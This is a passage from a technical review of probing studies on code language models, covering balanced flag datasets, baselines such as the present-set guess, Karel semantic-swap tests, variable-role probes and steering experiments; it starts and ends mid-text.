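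Line 5 runs in one of two cases for either value of `a`, and the same is true of `b`. Using one flag alone to predict whether line 5 runs therefore gives 50% accuracy.

Having both flags doesn't let a linear rule solve the task either. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose that the score w₁a + w₂b + c is positive exactly when line 5 runs. The two "yes" cases require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives

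w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0

The two "no" cases require c < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c < 0, and adding these gives

w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0

The two conditions can't both hold, so every linear rule gets at least one of the four cases wrong. The score a + b − 0.5 gets the other three right. It is positive whenever at least one flag is true, which is wrong only when both are.

Logistic regression doesn't learn that rule, because it minimises a loss, not the number of errors. When w₁, w₂ and c are all zero, it predicts 0.5 for every program. The slope of the loss with respect to w₁ is then the average of (0.5 − y)a, and only the two cases with a = 1 contribute. The one labelled "yes" contributes −0.5 and the one labelled "no" contributes +0.5, so the slope is zero. The slopes for w₂ and c are also zero. Since the loss is convex, the point where all three slopes are zero is its minimum, so the best fit predicts 0.5 for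 every program.

That result requires an exactly balanced training set. If the set contains slightly fewer programs in which both flags are true, the fit predicts "yes" whenever at least one flag is true and scores 75% on a balanced test set. If it contains slightly more of them, the fit gets only that case right and scores 25%. AUROC avoids this problem. When both weights are positive, one "no" case has the lowest score and the other the highest, so each "yes" case ranks above one and below the other. When the weights have opposite signs, the "yes" cases have the lowest and highest scores instead. The AUROC on a balanced test set is therefore 0.5 whatever the weights are. A study with this kind of label should report it alongside accuracy.

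The same cancellation occurs whenever the labels balance for every token at every position, so a logistic probe given all the tokens' embeddings side by side will learn to predict only the base rate. If a probe on a later layer does clearly better, that rules out the linear version of Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, in which the activations hold only a linear record of the surrounding words.

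Some other explanations remain possible. A count of adjacent word pairs could solve Leung's negation task, which had nearly the same form, so the two flags should be on separate lines. Untrained networks can mix two flags by chance, so an untrained baseline is necessary here. A trained model might also combine the flags as a by-product of other processing, without using the result to follow the branch.

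Other tasks can have the same property. For ten labels instead of two, the program could compute the last digit of a + b, where both are random digits. Knowing `a` leaves all ten answers equally likely, so a guess based on it is right only 10% of the time. The comparison task also improves if half the programs use `>` and half use `<`. When `a` is 1, line 5 never runs in the `>` programs and always runs in the `<` programs, so over the whole dataset no single number predicts the label and a logistic probe on the embeddings stays at chance. Within each half, however, `a` alone still gives 83% accuracy. A probe could therefore beat chance on an activation that records the combination of the operator and `a` but has no information about `b`, so the flags are the safer test.

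### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Balanced datasets consist largely of near-copies, because changing one flag reverses the label, so the split between training and test data matters more than usual. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used a dataset of paired question-answering prompts, one with a passage that agrees with the known answer and one with a passage altered to contradict it. When Yen split the prompts at random, many test prompts had their partner in the training set with the opposite label, and held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair on one side of the split raised it to 0.56.

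In the flag example, all four versions of a program with the same names and layout should go in the same split, either training or test. Holding out whole skeletons is stricter and tests whether the probe works on unfamiliar code or has only learned a rule for one template.

Yen also found that a high score on a small, uniform test set can mean very little. A probe trained on the question-answering prompts reached an AUROC of 0.98 on 170 statements about well-known people, some of which repeated an altered date while others restored the true one. At the same layer, 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. A test set of programs generated from a few templates could easily have the same weakness, so a probe that transfers to new skeletons should also have to beat random directions on those skeletons.

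### A generated benchmark without balanced answers

CUE-Bench, from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, follows much of the recipe. It contains 24,300 short Python programs in six families, each with a single-digit answer that the researchers checked by running the program. They drew names at random from shared pools and trained their probes on separately generated programs. One pair of families expresses the same computation in two ways, as a loop and as a series of repeated lines. A small example in that style is:

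```
p, q = 2, 3                  p, q = 2, 3
for i in range(2):           p, q = q, p + 2
    p, q = q, p + 2          p, q = q, p + 2
```

Both versions leave `p` at 4 but use different syntax, so a probe that works on both can't depend on the word `for`.

However, Chen and colleagues did not balance the answers. In the unrolled version, the number of updates is also part of the skeleton, and more updates tend to produce larger numbers. The simplest conditional programs return one of two digits written in the code, so guessing between them is right half the time. Averaged over the first 15% of layers, probe accuracy was already between 0.20 and 0.72, depending on the model and the family. Some of this accuracy may come from early computation, and Chen and colleagues point out that the probes' confidence in the right answer starts near chance and rises with depth. But skewed answers and answer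 digits written in the code would also raise the early scores, and a token baseline for each family would measure how much.

### TypeProbe

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) asked whether code models represent the types of values, such as whole numbers, text or lists. Software can work out a type without running the program, so a type isn't a computed label in the full sense. But in code without type annotations, finding the type of a function's result can take several steps. The dataset shows how the same label can be trivial in one language and hard in another.

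They generated 90,000 programs in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without. All three implement the same underlying programs, with names and literal values drawn separately for each form. Every program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of its name missing. A small program in the same style, without annotations, would be:

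```
def f_a(s):
    return s.upper()
def f_b(k):
    return k > 10
v = 512
r = f_?(v)
```

The missing function must be `f_b`, because 512 is a number and `upper` works only on text. The probes read the marker that tells the model to fill the gap, and predict which function belongs there, the type of its argument (a whole number here) and the type of its result (true or false). Gorgone and Carcassi use eight types and spread the combinations of input and output type evenly.

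The figures below are selectivity scores, in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Each probe was trained and tested on the same form of code.

| Label | Names | Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function called | random | 50 | 47 | 12 |
| Function called | misleading | 43 | 40 | 4 |
| Argument type | random | 87 | 86 | 84 |
| Argument type | misleading | 74 | 64 | 61 |
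| Result type | random | 91 | 83 | 44 |
| Result type | misleading | 80 | 69 | 32 |

The random labels add little to these numbers. Gorgone and Carcassi drew a new label for each example, so the control scored at about chance, and adding back 12.5 points for the eight-way tasks gives the approximate accuracy. They give 87.5 as the highest possible value for those tasks, but the value for Java is 91, so the control there must have scored 9% or less, a little below chance. Hewitt and Liang's original version, with one fixed label for each distinct token, wouldn't have worked either, because the probe always reads the same marker and every example would have received the same label.

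Annotations explain most of the difference between 91 and 44. In Java, the last line of the program above would begin `boolean r = f_`, so the answer appears a few tokens before the gap. It also appears in annotated Python, as `r: bool = f_`. The model only has to carry that token forward for the probe to succeed, so a high score in these two forms is weak evidence that the model has worked out the answer. The argument type is similarly easy in all three forms. In the paper's example, the argument is a variable just set to a literal, and `512` is recognizable as a number with or without an annotation.

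Unannotated Python is the only form in which the result type takes real work. The model has to find the type of `v`, find which function accepts it and infer what that function returns. CodeLlama's 44 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56.5%, which is far above the one-in-eight chance level. But only two functions are in scope. If their return types are independent, they coincide one time in eight, and a probe that detected both types and chose between them at random would be right

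1/8 + (7/8 × 1/2) = 56.25%

of the time. That is almost exactly what CodeLlama's probe achieved. SantaCoder, a smaller model with 1.1 billion parameters, reached about 52.5%. The probes for which function belongs in the gap point the same way, since in unannotated Python they were right only about 62% of the time for CodeLlama and 54% for SantaCoder, where guessing gives 50%. The result is therefore consistent with activations that record what both functions return and contain little about which one the program calls.

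The version with misleading names is a good additional test. Every variable is named for a wrong type, such as `var_str` for a number, and every function for a wrong return type. The training names were random, so the probes could not learn that names indicate types. CodeLlama's scores still fell by 11 to 23 points on the two type tasks, so the names must have affected the activations along the directions the probes use. Most of the signal in Java and annotated Python survived. Gorgone and Carcassi describe the robustness as partial, which seems right.

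They also tested each probe on the other forms of code. A CodeLlama probe for argument type trained only on Java scored 73 on unannotated Python, and a SantaCoder probe trained only on unannotated Python scored 73 on Java. Java and Python write lists and declarations differently, so the models seem to represent types in a partly shared way. For the result type, however, CodeLlama's Java-trained probe scored 91 on Java, 45 on annotated Python and 4 on unannotated Python, as one would expect if it had learned to read the declaration.

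### Guessing among the values in the prompt

When the answer is one of several values already in the prompt, as in the choice between two return types, a fair baseline is a guess among those values, not among all possible ones. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) call this the present-set baseline in *Legible Failures*. For K candidates, it is 1/K.

Each prompt listed eight pairings of a noun with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens as interference. The model then had to give the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairings were new for every prompt, so no noun predicted its action. Guessing among all 25 action words would be right 4% of the time, and guessing among the eight in the prompt 12.5%. The analysis included only prompts that the model answered wrongly. On those, linear probes still recovered the right action 19.6 percentage points more often than the present-set baseline,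 on average across 14 models.

A further control kept the list identical and changed only the question. A probe that had learned to pick the most recent action, or any other single action in the list, would give the same answer to all eight questions and be right once. The probes beat this one-in-eight accuracy in 15 of 16 models, by 37 points on average. Changing the question is also a convenient way to balance labels for code, because asking about a different variable or supplying a different input changes the label but not the program.

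Looking up a pairing is still copying. In one variant, a later instruction replaced one of the pairings, as an assignment replaces a variable's value. On the examples where one model failed, the probe's accuracy was close to the present-set baseline.

### Final values in real programs

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a follow-up by two of the same researchers, switched to computed values as labels. The researchers ran reference solutions from two sets of Python exercises under Python's tracer and recorded a variable's final value. The four code models they tested gave the right value 70–75% of the time.

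The probe clearly beat a guess over the whole vocabulary in three of the four models, but it didn't clearly beat a guess among the values in the prompt in any of them. Its accuracy was roughly 28–37%, which is 2.8 to 3.7 times the whole-vocabulary chance level of 10% but only 0.9 to 1.2 times the present-set level of 31%. For every model, the confidence interval included the present-set level. The probes favoured the executed value over the most recent one (0.25 against 0.12), so they weren't simply picking the last number. As in the earlier study, the comparison appears to cover only programs that the model got wrong, where it is least likely to have computed the value. The result therefore doesn't rule out the probes being more accurate on the other programs.

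In two other tests, probes also recovered what the prompt stated much better than what followed from it. In a task that tracks objects moving between boxes, they recovered the original contents with an accuracy of 0.54–0.87 and the current contents with an accuracy of 0.00–0.29. On CRUXEval-O, where a model predicts a function's output, they recovered the input at 12.7 to 16.0 times chance and the output at 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

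The one positive result came from programs that required a model to follow a variable's value and whose answer did not appear in the text. Probes on six models recovered the correct answer from failed attempts at 5.8 to 9.3 times the 1/K level. These multiples aren't directly comparable with the others, because a value missing from the prompt can't be guessed from the values in it. The probes also never did better than the model's own output scores, where the correct value often ranked second.

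### Steering with the probe's answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer to the probe's when the two disagreed. They added a vector to the residual stream at the last token, pointing from the average activation for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's. On a version of the lookup task with six pairings, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. A random vector of the same length corrected only 2–18% of failures. Pointing the vector towards the true answer corrected 18–100%, depending on the model, so intervening at this site changed some models' answers far more reliably than others'.

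In the follow-up, the benefit of steering appeared late in training. For Pythia-1.4B, steering slightly lowered overall accuracy at step 8,000, from 0.255 to 0.238, but raised it from 0.323 to 0.753 at the final step. At step 8,000, steering toward the true answer corrected 239 of 298 failures, while steering toward the probe's answer corrected 56. The activations were therefore already steerable, and steering fell short because it aimed at the wrong answers.

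The most useful control comes from a second kind of intervention, in which Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the probe's answer into the prompt before the question instead of editing activations. This raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average across six models. Writing a wrong answer in the same format lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average, so the benefit came from the answer's content and not from the extra text.

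That control failed on executed Python. For the DeepSeek model, which gave the cleanest result, the probe's value still did better than a wrong one (0.49 against 0.33). But the wrong value also corrected errors in every model, so a correction alone can't show that the probe had found a computed value. With only about three candidate values per program, anything that moves a model off its wrong answer may sometimes land it on the right one. The follow-up concludes that its method could not separate what the model had computed from what the prompt already displayed. It suggests that a decisive test needs answers that don't appear in the prompt, enough errors to analyse, and a comparison with the model's own output scores.

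### The price of balance

Testing a model on balanced programs addresses a narrower question than most researchers start with. Few programmers write two flags as literals and then test whether they differ, and natural code has many regularities that balancing removes. A model may rely partly on those regularities to follow ordinary loops. If so, failure on balanced programs would be weak evidence about how it processes ordinary code. Success would show that the model can represent a computed fact under artificial conditions, but not whether it does so when an easier cue is available. Editing natural programs keeps the code more realistic but gives researchers less control.

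A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one because the model may be unable to do the task, leaving nothing for a probe to find. Model accuracy on the lookup task ranged from 11% for Pythia-410M to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and the probe on Pythia-410M also did no better than the present-set baseline. Researchers should therefore test the model on the same question and the same programs before drawing conclusions from a failed probe.

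If the model answers correctly and the probe fails, the probe probably uses the wrong layer or token position, or too little training data. A language model's last step is a linear readout, so a correct answer must be linearly readable at the final layer and position. For the same reason, a probe there may only be reading the answer the model is about to output. A position before the question, such as the colon on line 4, is a better test of whether the model computes the branch as it reads the program.

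Studying only the model's errors has the opposite problem, because a strong model makes too few. Qwen2.5-14B got about four of 200 test prompts wrong, and Ravulapalli and colleagues did not report probe accuracy on its errors. On CRUXEval-O, the follow-up had 7 to 12 errors per model, fewer than the minimum of 40 it had set, so the lack of an effect there is not evidence that the models lacked the answer.

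## Editing programs and changing what they mean

Balanced programs break the link between grammar and behaviour, but few of them look like ordinary code. Researchers can also break the link by keeping a program's text and changing what its instructions mean, or by rewriting the text without changing what the program does.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard used the first approach. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on programs for Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 by 8 grid. They kept five instructions: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. They left out loops and conditions, so every instruction ran exactly once and in order.

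Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of grids showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program itself, which had six to ten instructions. The examples never included the grids between instructions. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard then recorded the model's activations, averaged over all layers, as it wrote each instruction. They ran the programs and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot: which way it faced, how far it was from its starting square, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. For the state after the instruction the model was about to write, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. Over the second half of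 training, the linear probe's score rose with the share of correct programs, and the two were strongly correlated (R² = 0.904).

The model couldn't have recalled these states from its training data. Training programs had at least six instructions, so no final grid showed the world after only one to five. The probes still did much better than guessing at those depths. After three instructions, the linear probe identified the robot's direction, out of four possible directions, 49.8% of the time.

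### The syntactic record hypothesis

The probes could have succeeded even if the model never tracked the robot's state. The model's activations might contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to execute those instructions, since it is trained on the true states. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. It is a version of the context-only hypothesis for programs.

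They tested it as follows:

1. Keep the programs and the recorded activations exactly as they are.
2. Give the instructions new meanings.
3. Run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and record the new states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations.

If the activations record only the program's text, the new probe can learn to interpret that text under the new rules and should score as well as the old one. The new probe should score worse if the activations hold the robot's actual state, because it would have to convert that state into a different one.

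Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings. The "flip" set swaps only `turnLeft` and `turnRight`. The "adversarial" set changes all five instructions: `pickMarker` and `turnLeft` turn the robot right, `putMarker` and `move` turn it left, and `turnRight` moves it forward. In the table, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby.

| Instruction | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
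|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | east, (0, 0) | west, (0, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
| `move` | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | west, (0, 1) |
| `putMarker` | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | south, (0, 1) |
| `turnLeft` | north, (1, 0) | north, (−1, 0) | west, (0, 1) |
| `move` | north, (1, 1) | north, (−1, 1) | south, (0, 1) |

The flip path is a mirror image of the original, while the adversarial path has little in common with it. All the probes scored lower on the new states (in percent):

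| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard concluded that the activations contain more than a syntactic record. The test also worked as a control early in training, when the model kept writing the same few programs. At one stage, it answered every prompt with nine `pickMarker` instructions. Probe scores were high then because there was so little to learn, but they were about as high for the flip meanings, so the difference was close to zero.

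### Whether the new meanings are as easy to derive

A lower score counts against the syntactic record only if the new states are as easy to work out from the text as the old ones. Jin and Rinard set two conditions to keep the comparison fair. The new meanings may only reassign existing actions, so no instruction can start to mean a diagonal jump, and instructions must combine into a program in the same way as before. Under these conditions, a probe can interpret the record by the same kind of procedure, but that procedure can still be harder to learn.

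The adversarial meanings make the robot's direction harder to predict. Only two of the five original instructions change it, whereas four of the adversarial ones do. Suppose all five instructions are equally common and a probe knows only which way the robot faced at the start. After one instruction under the original meanings, guessing that the direction is unchanged is right 60% of the time. Under the adversarial meanings, the robot has turned right 40% of the time, turned left 40% and kept its direction 20%, so no guess is right more than 40% of the time. A probe that reads an incomplete record would therefore lose accuracy even if the model had never tracked the robot.

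A breakdown by feature fits this explanation. In a version of the experiment described below, the adversarial meanings lowered the linear probe's score by 4 to 25 points on direction, 1 to 6 on position and less than 3 on obstacles. Most of the loss was on direction, the feature that the new meanings make harder to derive, although a model that really tracked direction might produce the same pattern.

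Jin and Rinard argue that the smaller loss under the flip meanings supports their conclusion, because a mirror image is easier to compute from the robot's true state. But the difference in difficulty would also make that loss smaller. The flip result on its own is better evidence, because swapping left and right keeps the number of turns the same.

### What the final grids give away

The flip result has a different problem. The prompt included the five final grids, which show where the robot ended up under the original meanings. Activations that only recorded the prompt would therefore help a probe predict the true states much more than the mirrored ones, especially near the end of a program.

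In an appendix, Jin and Rinard repeated the experiment with every final grid replaced by an empty one and with randomly sampled programs instead of the model's own. For the state after the instructions already written, the flip meanings lowered the linear probe's score by 4.5 points with the original final grids and by 0.7 points with empty ones. For the probe with two hidden layers, the drop shrank from 1.7 points to 0.1. This suggests that the final grids accounted for most of the flip result, although the model had never seen prompts with empty final grids and might have processed them poorly.

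The authors reply that flip is a very demanding comparison. A probe that can read the robot's true state and its starting direction can often compute the mirrored state by reflection, so it may score well on both even if the model tracks the robot. This seems right, and it means neither set of meanings settles the question, because flip is fair but barely sensitive to tracking, and the adversarial set, though sensitive, is an unfair comparison. The adversarial loss remained when the final grids were hidden, at 9.1 points for the linear probe and 4.8 for the largest probe.

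### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, acknowledged both problems and worked out when a lower score does count. Let T be the true meanings and N the new ones, and let acc(A, B) be the accuracy of a probe for states under meanings B, when the language model trained on a language with meanings A. The question is how much training on the true meanings helped the model to represent the true states:

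effect = acc(T, T) − acc(N, T)

Measuring the second term would require training another language model. The test with new meanings measures something cheaper:

drop = acc(T, T) − acc(T, N)

If acc(T, N) is at least as large as acc(N, T), the drop can't exceed the effect, so a positive drop guarantees a positive effect. Jin and Rinard also require acc(N, N) to be at least as large as acc(T, T), which means the new states must be no harder to probe in a model trained on the new meanings than the true states are in the real model. The adversarial set may well fail this second condition, because it redefines two instructions that didn't affect the robot's movement as turns.

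Jin and Rinard's new meanings permute only three instructions. `turnRight` turns the robot left, `turnLeft` moves it forward, and `move` turns it right. The language still has two turns, one forward move and two marker instructions that don't affect the robot's path. Since the training programs are random, the two languages differ only in which name goes with which action. Exchanging T and N therefore makes no difference, and both conditions hold. They also sampled the test programs at random and replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting grid.

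The drop remained. For states after 6 to 10 instructions, the probes with one and two hidden layers scored about 48% and 51%, and the new meanings lowered these scores by about 12 and 15 points. For states at other depths, which never appeared as final grids in training, the scores were higher, at 52% and 58%, but the drops were only 4 and 7 points. The states with higher accuracy thus gave weaker evidence of tracking. The linear probe had the lowest scores and the smallest drops, but its scores also fell.

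Swapping only left and right again gave differences scattered around zero. Jin and Rinard argue that one such null result doesn't count against tracking, and that one positive result from a valid set of meanings is enough to support it. Their argument is mathematically sound, because the drop is a lower bound on the effect. But a researcher who tries many sets of meanings should report all of them, since some drops will be positive by chance.

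A positive effect shows that training on these meanings produced activations that fit them better than other meanings. This rules out a neutral list of instructions, but the activations could still hold a list whose format reflects the meanings. For example, the list might store the two turns in a similar way because they have similar effects, and leave the probe to do part of the tracking. The size of the drop doesn't show how much of the tracking the model has done.

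The method is also hard to apply to models trained on ordinary code. In Python, `+` and `-` differ in how often and where they occur, so swapping their meanings doesn't produce an equally natural language. Other swaps change too little. If `==` and `!=` swapped meanings in the earlier example with two flags, every "yes" would become a "no", and a linear probe could match its old score by reversing the signs of its weights.

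### Eleven roles for variables

With natural code, it is easier to edit the program. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* takes its labels from a classification of eleven variable roles in the psychology of programming, which describe how a variable's value develops. In the function `total`, `ns` is a fixed value, `n` is a walker because it moves through a collection, and `x` is a gatherer because it accumulates data. Other roles include the stepper, which advances predictably; the one-way flag, which changes at most once; and the most-wanted holder, which keeps the best value so far.

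A role depends on how several statements relate. Both `i = i + 1` and `x = x + n` are additions, but in a loop the first usually makes `i` a stepper and the second makes `x` a gatherer. But the researchers found the roles by static analysis, without running the code, so a role isn't a computed label in the sense used here. Their software labelled variables in 126,926 files. When a person checked 660 variables, 85.5% of the roles the software assigned were correct, and it found 67.8% of the roles the person identified.

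The researchers paired each variable that had a given role with one that lacked it. Both variables came from the same language, had the same kind of declaration and appeared in code that looked as similar as possible. The test set had 4,238 pairs. On five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished variables with the role from those without it with an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.913, averaged over roles and four layers.

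Matching had not removed all the surface cues. For most-wanted holders, a classifier given only short strings of characters from the code had an average precision of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the probes. Average precision, like AUROC, measures how well a classifier ranks examples, and uninformative scores would give an average precision of 0.50 here. These variables usually come with a comparison or a call to `min` or `max`, which are easy to spot.

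The models did much worse than the probes when asked about roles. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B answered about 66% of these questions correctly on similar pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The probes had trained on more than 5,000 labelled pairs, so they may have learned the software's rules for assigning roles better than the models could from the prompt.

### Edits that remove a role

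A stricter test changes the code so that the variable loses its role. For instance, replacing `x = x + n` with `x = n` in `total` turns `x` from a gatherer into a variable that holds the latest value above 2. On [1, 3, 5], the function then returns 5 instead of 8, although its text is almost unchanged.

The researchers produced 1,698 pairs of originals and edits, and used language models to check that each edit removed the role. The probes gave the original the higher score in 81–88% of pairs. Names alone can't distinguish the two programs, since the edits leave them unchanged, but the classifier that saw strings of characters still ranked 75% of pairs correctly. It could do this because removing a role changes some tokens, and those tokens are a clue. The probes' advantage over that classifier is therefore about 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 31 to 38 over guessing.

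A probe's accuracy depends heavily on where it reads the activations. In `x = x + n`, the first `x` comes before the expression that determines its role. A model that reads from left to right computes the same vector for that `x` whether the right-hand side is `x + n` or `n`, so the probe gives both versions the same score unless the edit also changes earlier code. At one of the layers tested, probes ranked 50–59% of pairs correctly when reading at the variable and 79–92% when reading at the end of the statement.

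For the main results, the researchers used a third position. They inserted a new reference to the variable after the statement, such as `print(x)`, and read the activations at the variable's name there. This gave 86–92% at the same layer. The inserted reference changes the program slightly, but scores were also good at the end of unmodified statements, which suggests that the reference didn't create the signal.

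### When ranking and classification disagree

The same probes failed at a seemingly easier yes-or-no task. They classified 68–71% of the edited variables as still having the role they had lost. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on originals and on edits, was 61–64%. This implies that they correctly classified at least 90% of the originals, so their main error was false positives.

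A probe can rank well and classify badly. Suppose its score is the sum of two parts, one from the surrounding code and one from the statement that defines the role, and the threshold for "yes" is 2.

| Variable | Surrounding code | Defining statement | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherer | 3 | 1 | 4 | yes |
| Same variable after the edit | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| Ordinary non-gatherer | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

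This probe scores every original 4 and its edit 3, so it ranks them correctly, and it separates gatherers from ordinary variables perfectly. But it also classifies every edited variable as a gatherer. The researchers had set their thresholds on ordinary pairs, in which the surrounding code usually differs too, so the fitting did not penalise a probe for relying on that code.

Raising the threshold to 3.5 would solve the problem in this example. But no fixed threshold would work if the surrounding code contributed 3 for one variable and 6 for another, because the second variable's edited version would score 6 and the first variable's original only 4. Comparing each original with its own edit cancels the contribution of the surrounding code. The ranking result is evidence that the activations respond to the defining statement, but the classification result shows that the same probe would be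 a poor detector on edited code.

The same problem is easier to see in single features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, some of which people can describe in words. In Gemma 3 4B, one feature described as "boolean data types" separated one-way flags from matched variables with an AUROC of 0.949. On originals and edits, its AUROC was 0.354, worse than guessing. A variable that no longer behaves as a one-way flag may still hold a true-or-false value, so the feature probably detected the variable's type rather than its role.

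The researchers also trained probes on activations that a sparse autoencoder had compressed and rebuilt. These probes kept most of the original probes' score on ordinary pairs, with an AUROC of 0.857–0.881, but ranked edits 4 to 12 points less accurately, so the rebuilt activations had lost some of the information about defining statements.

### Renaming the variable

Renaming tests the reverse, because it changes a variable's name but not its role. A variable called `k7` can accumulate values as well as one called `total`. The researchers gave neutral names to both variables in 100 pairs per role, without changing the probes. The probes' AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to 0.878–0.887. The AUROC of a classifier based on names alone fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is about chance.

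The probes therefore depend little on the variable's own name. Removing the clue in a name is a milder test than using a misleading name that points to a wrong answer, as TypeProbe does. The other variable names and the comments also stayed the same, so a comment such as "running total" could still reveal the role. Renaming affected individual answers more than the ranking, changing the probe's yes-or-no answer for about one variable in nine.

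The probes for steppers also did better in Python (AUROC 0.972) than in JavaScript (0.682), even though they had trained on both. A probe for an abstract role should work about equally well in the two languages if the labels are equally good. The gap suggests that part of the Python score comes from familiar constructions such as `for i in range(10)`.

### Steering towards a role

The researchers then tried to change which roles appeared in code that the models wrote for short Python exercises with tests. In Gemma 3 12B, removing a feature associated with a role made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those 131 programs passed their tests. In the two smaller Gemma models, 2 of 41 and 4 of 72 such programs passed. Broken code often lacks the role because it lacks a working loop, so a disappearance alone is weak evidence that the feature controls the role.

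When Gemma 2 2B left out a role that the reference solution used, adding a feature made the role appear in only 10–19% of cases. Across all three models, neither adding nor removing features changed roles in passing programs clearly more often than random features did.

A separate experiment steered the models along the probes' own directions. The researchers chose the steering strength on practice tasks, allowing almost no loss of correctness. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero. In the other, the probe's direction introduced a most-wanted holder in three of five programs, but only one of those passed its tests, and a random direction also produced one passing program. With so few tasks, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. The experiments give no good evidence that researchers can control roles by steering along the directions that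 predict them.

### Loops and their unrolled twins

Unlike renaming, unrolling a loop changes the structure of a program, because it replaces the loop with the same statements written out one after another. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which unrolling lowered models' accuracy more than the other rewrites tested. They found a similar drop in their CUE-Bench, which pairs lo
programs with unrolled versions. Their counts imply that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered about 42% of the loop versions correctly and 34% of the unrolled ones.

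To find where the two versions diverge, they took two measurements at each layer. One was a linear probe for the answer. For the other, they copied the vector at the last token into a run whose prompt contained the question but not the program, then ran the remaining layers. If the model then gave the right answer, its later layers could use what that vector contained.

Across 16 models, the probe first found the answer at similar depths for both forms, on average 12% of the way through the network for loops and 16% for unrolled code. In a 28-layer network, the difference is about one layer. The two forms differed more on the second measurement. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe found the answer at some layer for nearly all programs of both kinds, but for 33% of those loops and 45% of those unrolled versions, there was no layer at which both measurements were correct.

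The similarity in the probe results is weaker evidence than it appears. A random guess among ten digits is right 10% of the time, and at least one of four independent guesses is right 34% of the time. Probes at neighbouring layers aren't independent, but the probe at the first correct layer will still sometimes be right by chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis requiring two or three correct layers in a row, and the difference between loops and unrolled code remained.

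They also fitted separate probes for the two forms, so similar scores don't show that the model represents the answer the same way in both. Training a probe on loops and testing it on their unrolled versions would test that better. If the probe relied on loop syntax, or on an encoding specific to loops, its accuracy should fall.

To find what produced the difference, Chen and colleagues studied 107 pairs in which each update changes two variables. The loop and unrolled versions stayed close up to layer 21, after which the loop version increasingly favoured the right answer. Copying the outputs of two late feed-forward networks from the loop run into the unrolled run closed 83% of the gap and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying only one of the two outputs closed 60% and corrected one answer, while copying the same network's output from an unrelated program closed 30% and corrected none.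 It is fairer to compare this 30% with the 60% than with the 83%, which suggests that about half of the single-network effect was specific to the matching program.

Rewriting a program without changing its meaning can change the model's output even when a probe reads the answer from the model's activations equally well before and after. A stable probe result therefore does not show that the model is robust to the rewrite.

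### Similarity after renaming and rewriting

Yin et al. studied how rewriting programs affects their vectors, without choosing a label to predict. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares two sets of vectors by how the vectors within each set relate to each other. If an edit changes nothing that a layer represents, programs with similar vectors before the edit should still have similar vectors after it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the middle layers were the least sensitive to both renaming and changes in the code's syntax.

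Yin et al. conclude that the middle layers hold abstract concepts shared across programming languages. They also used vectors from these layers, without further training, to detect pairs of programs that do the same thing, which gives their conclusion some practical support.

A representation of behaviour must be stable under rewriting, but stability alone does not show that a layer represents behaviour. A layer that recorded only a program's topic, such as sorting or file handling, or nothing about the program at all, would also change very little when someone renamed the variables or restructured a loop.

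A better test includes an edit that changes a program's meaning but hardly any of its text. The expression `sum(n for n in ns if n > 2)` returns the same result as `total` but shares little of its layout. Changing `>` to `<` on line 4 of `total` alters one character but drops the result on [1, 3, 5] from 8 to 1. A layer that represents behaviour should place the original closer to the one-line version than to the version with the changed operator.

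Rizwan and colleagues ran this kind of test on English sentences and found that errors caused by shared words were most common in the middle layers, the same region that Yin et al. found most stable for code. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and texts differed. But they show why we can't treat stability under rewriting as evidence of meaning until the same layers also pass a test with small edits that change what the program does.

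## Probes for correct, failing and vulnerable code

When a language model writes the code, a researcher can't balance the labels in advance. The labels come from running each program against a test suite, and how often programs pass depends heavily on the task's difficulty. A probe can therefore predict the label from the task's difficulty alone.

Suppose a model makes many attempts at each of a large number of tasks. It passes 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt at an easy task a score of 1 and every attempt at a hard task a score of 0. Easy tasks account for 90% of the passing attempts and 10% of the failing ones, so a random pass and a random fail compare as follows:

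| Passing attempt | Failing attempt | Share of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
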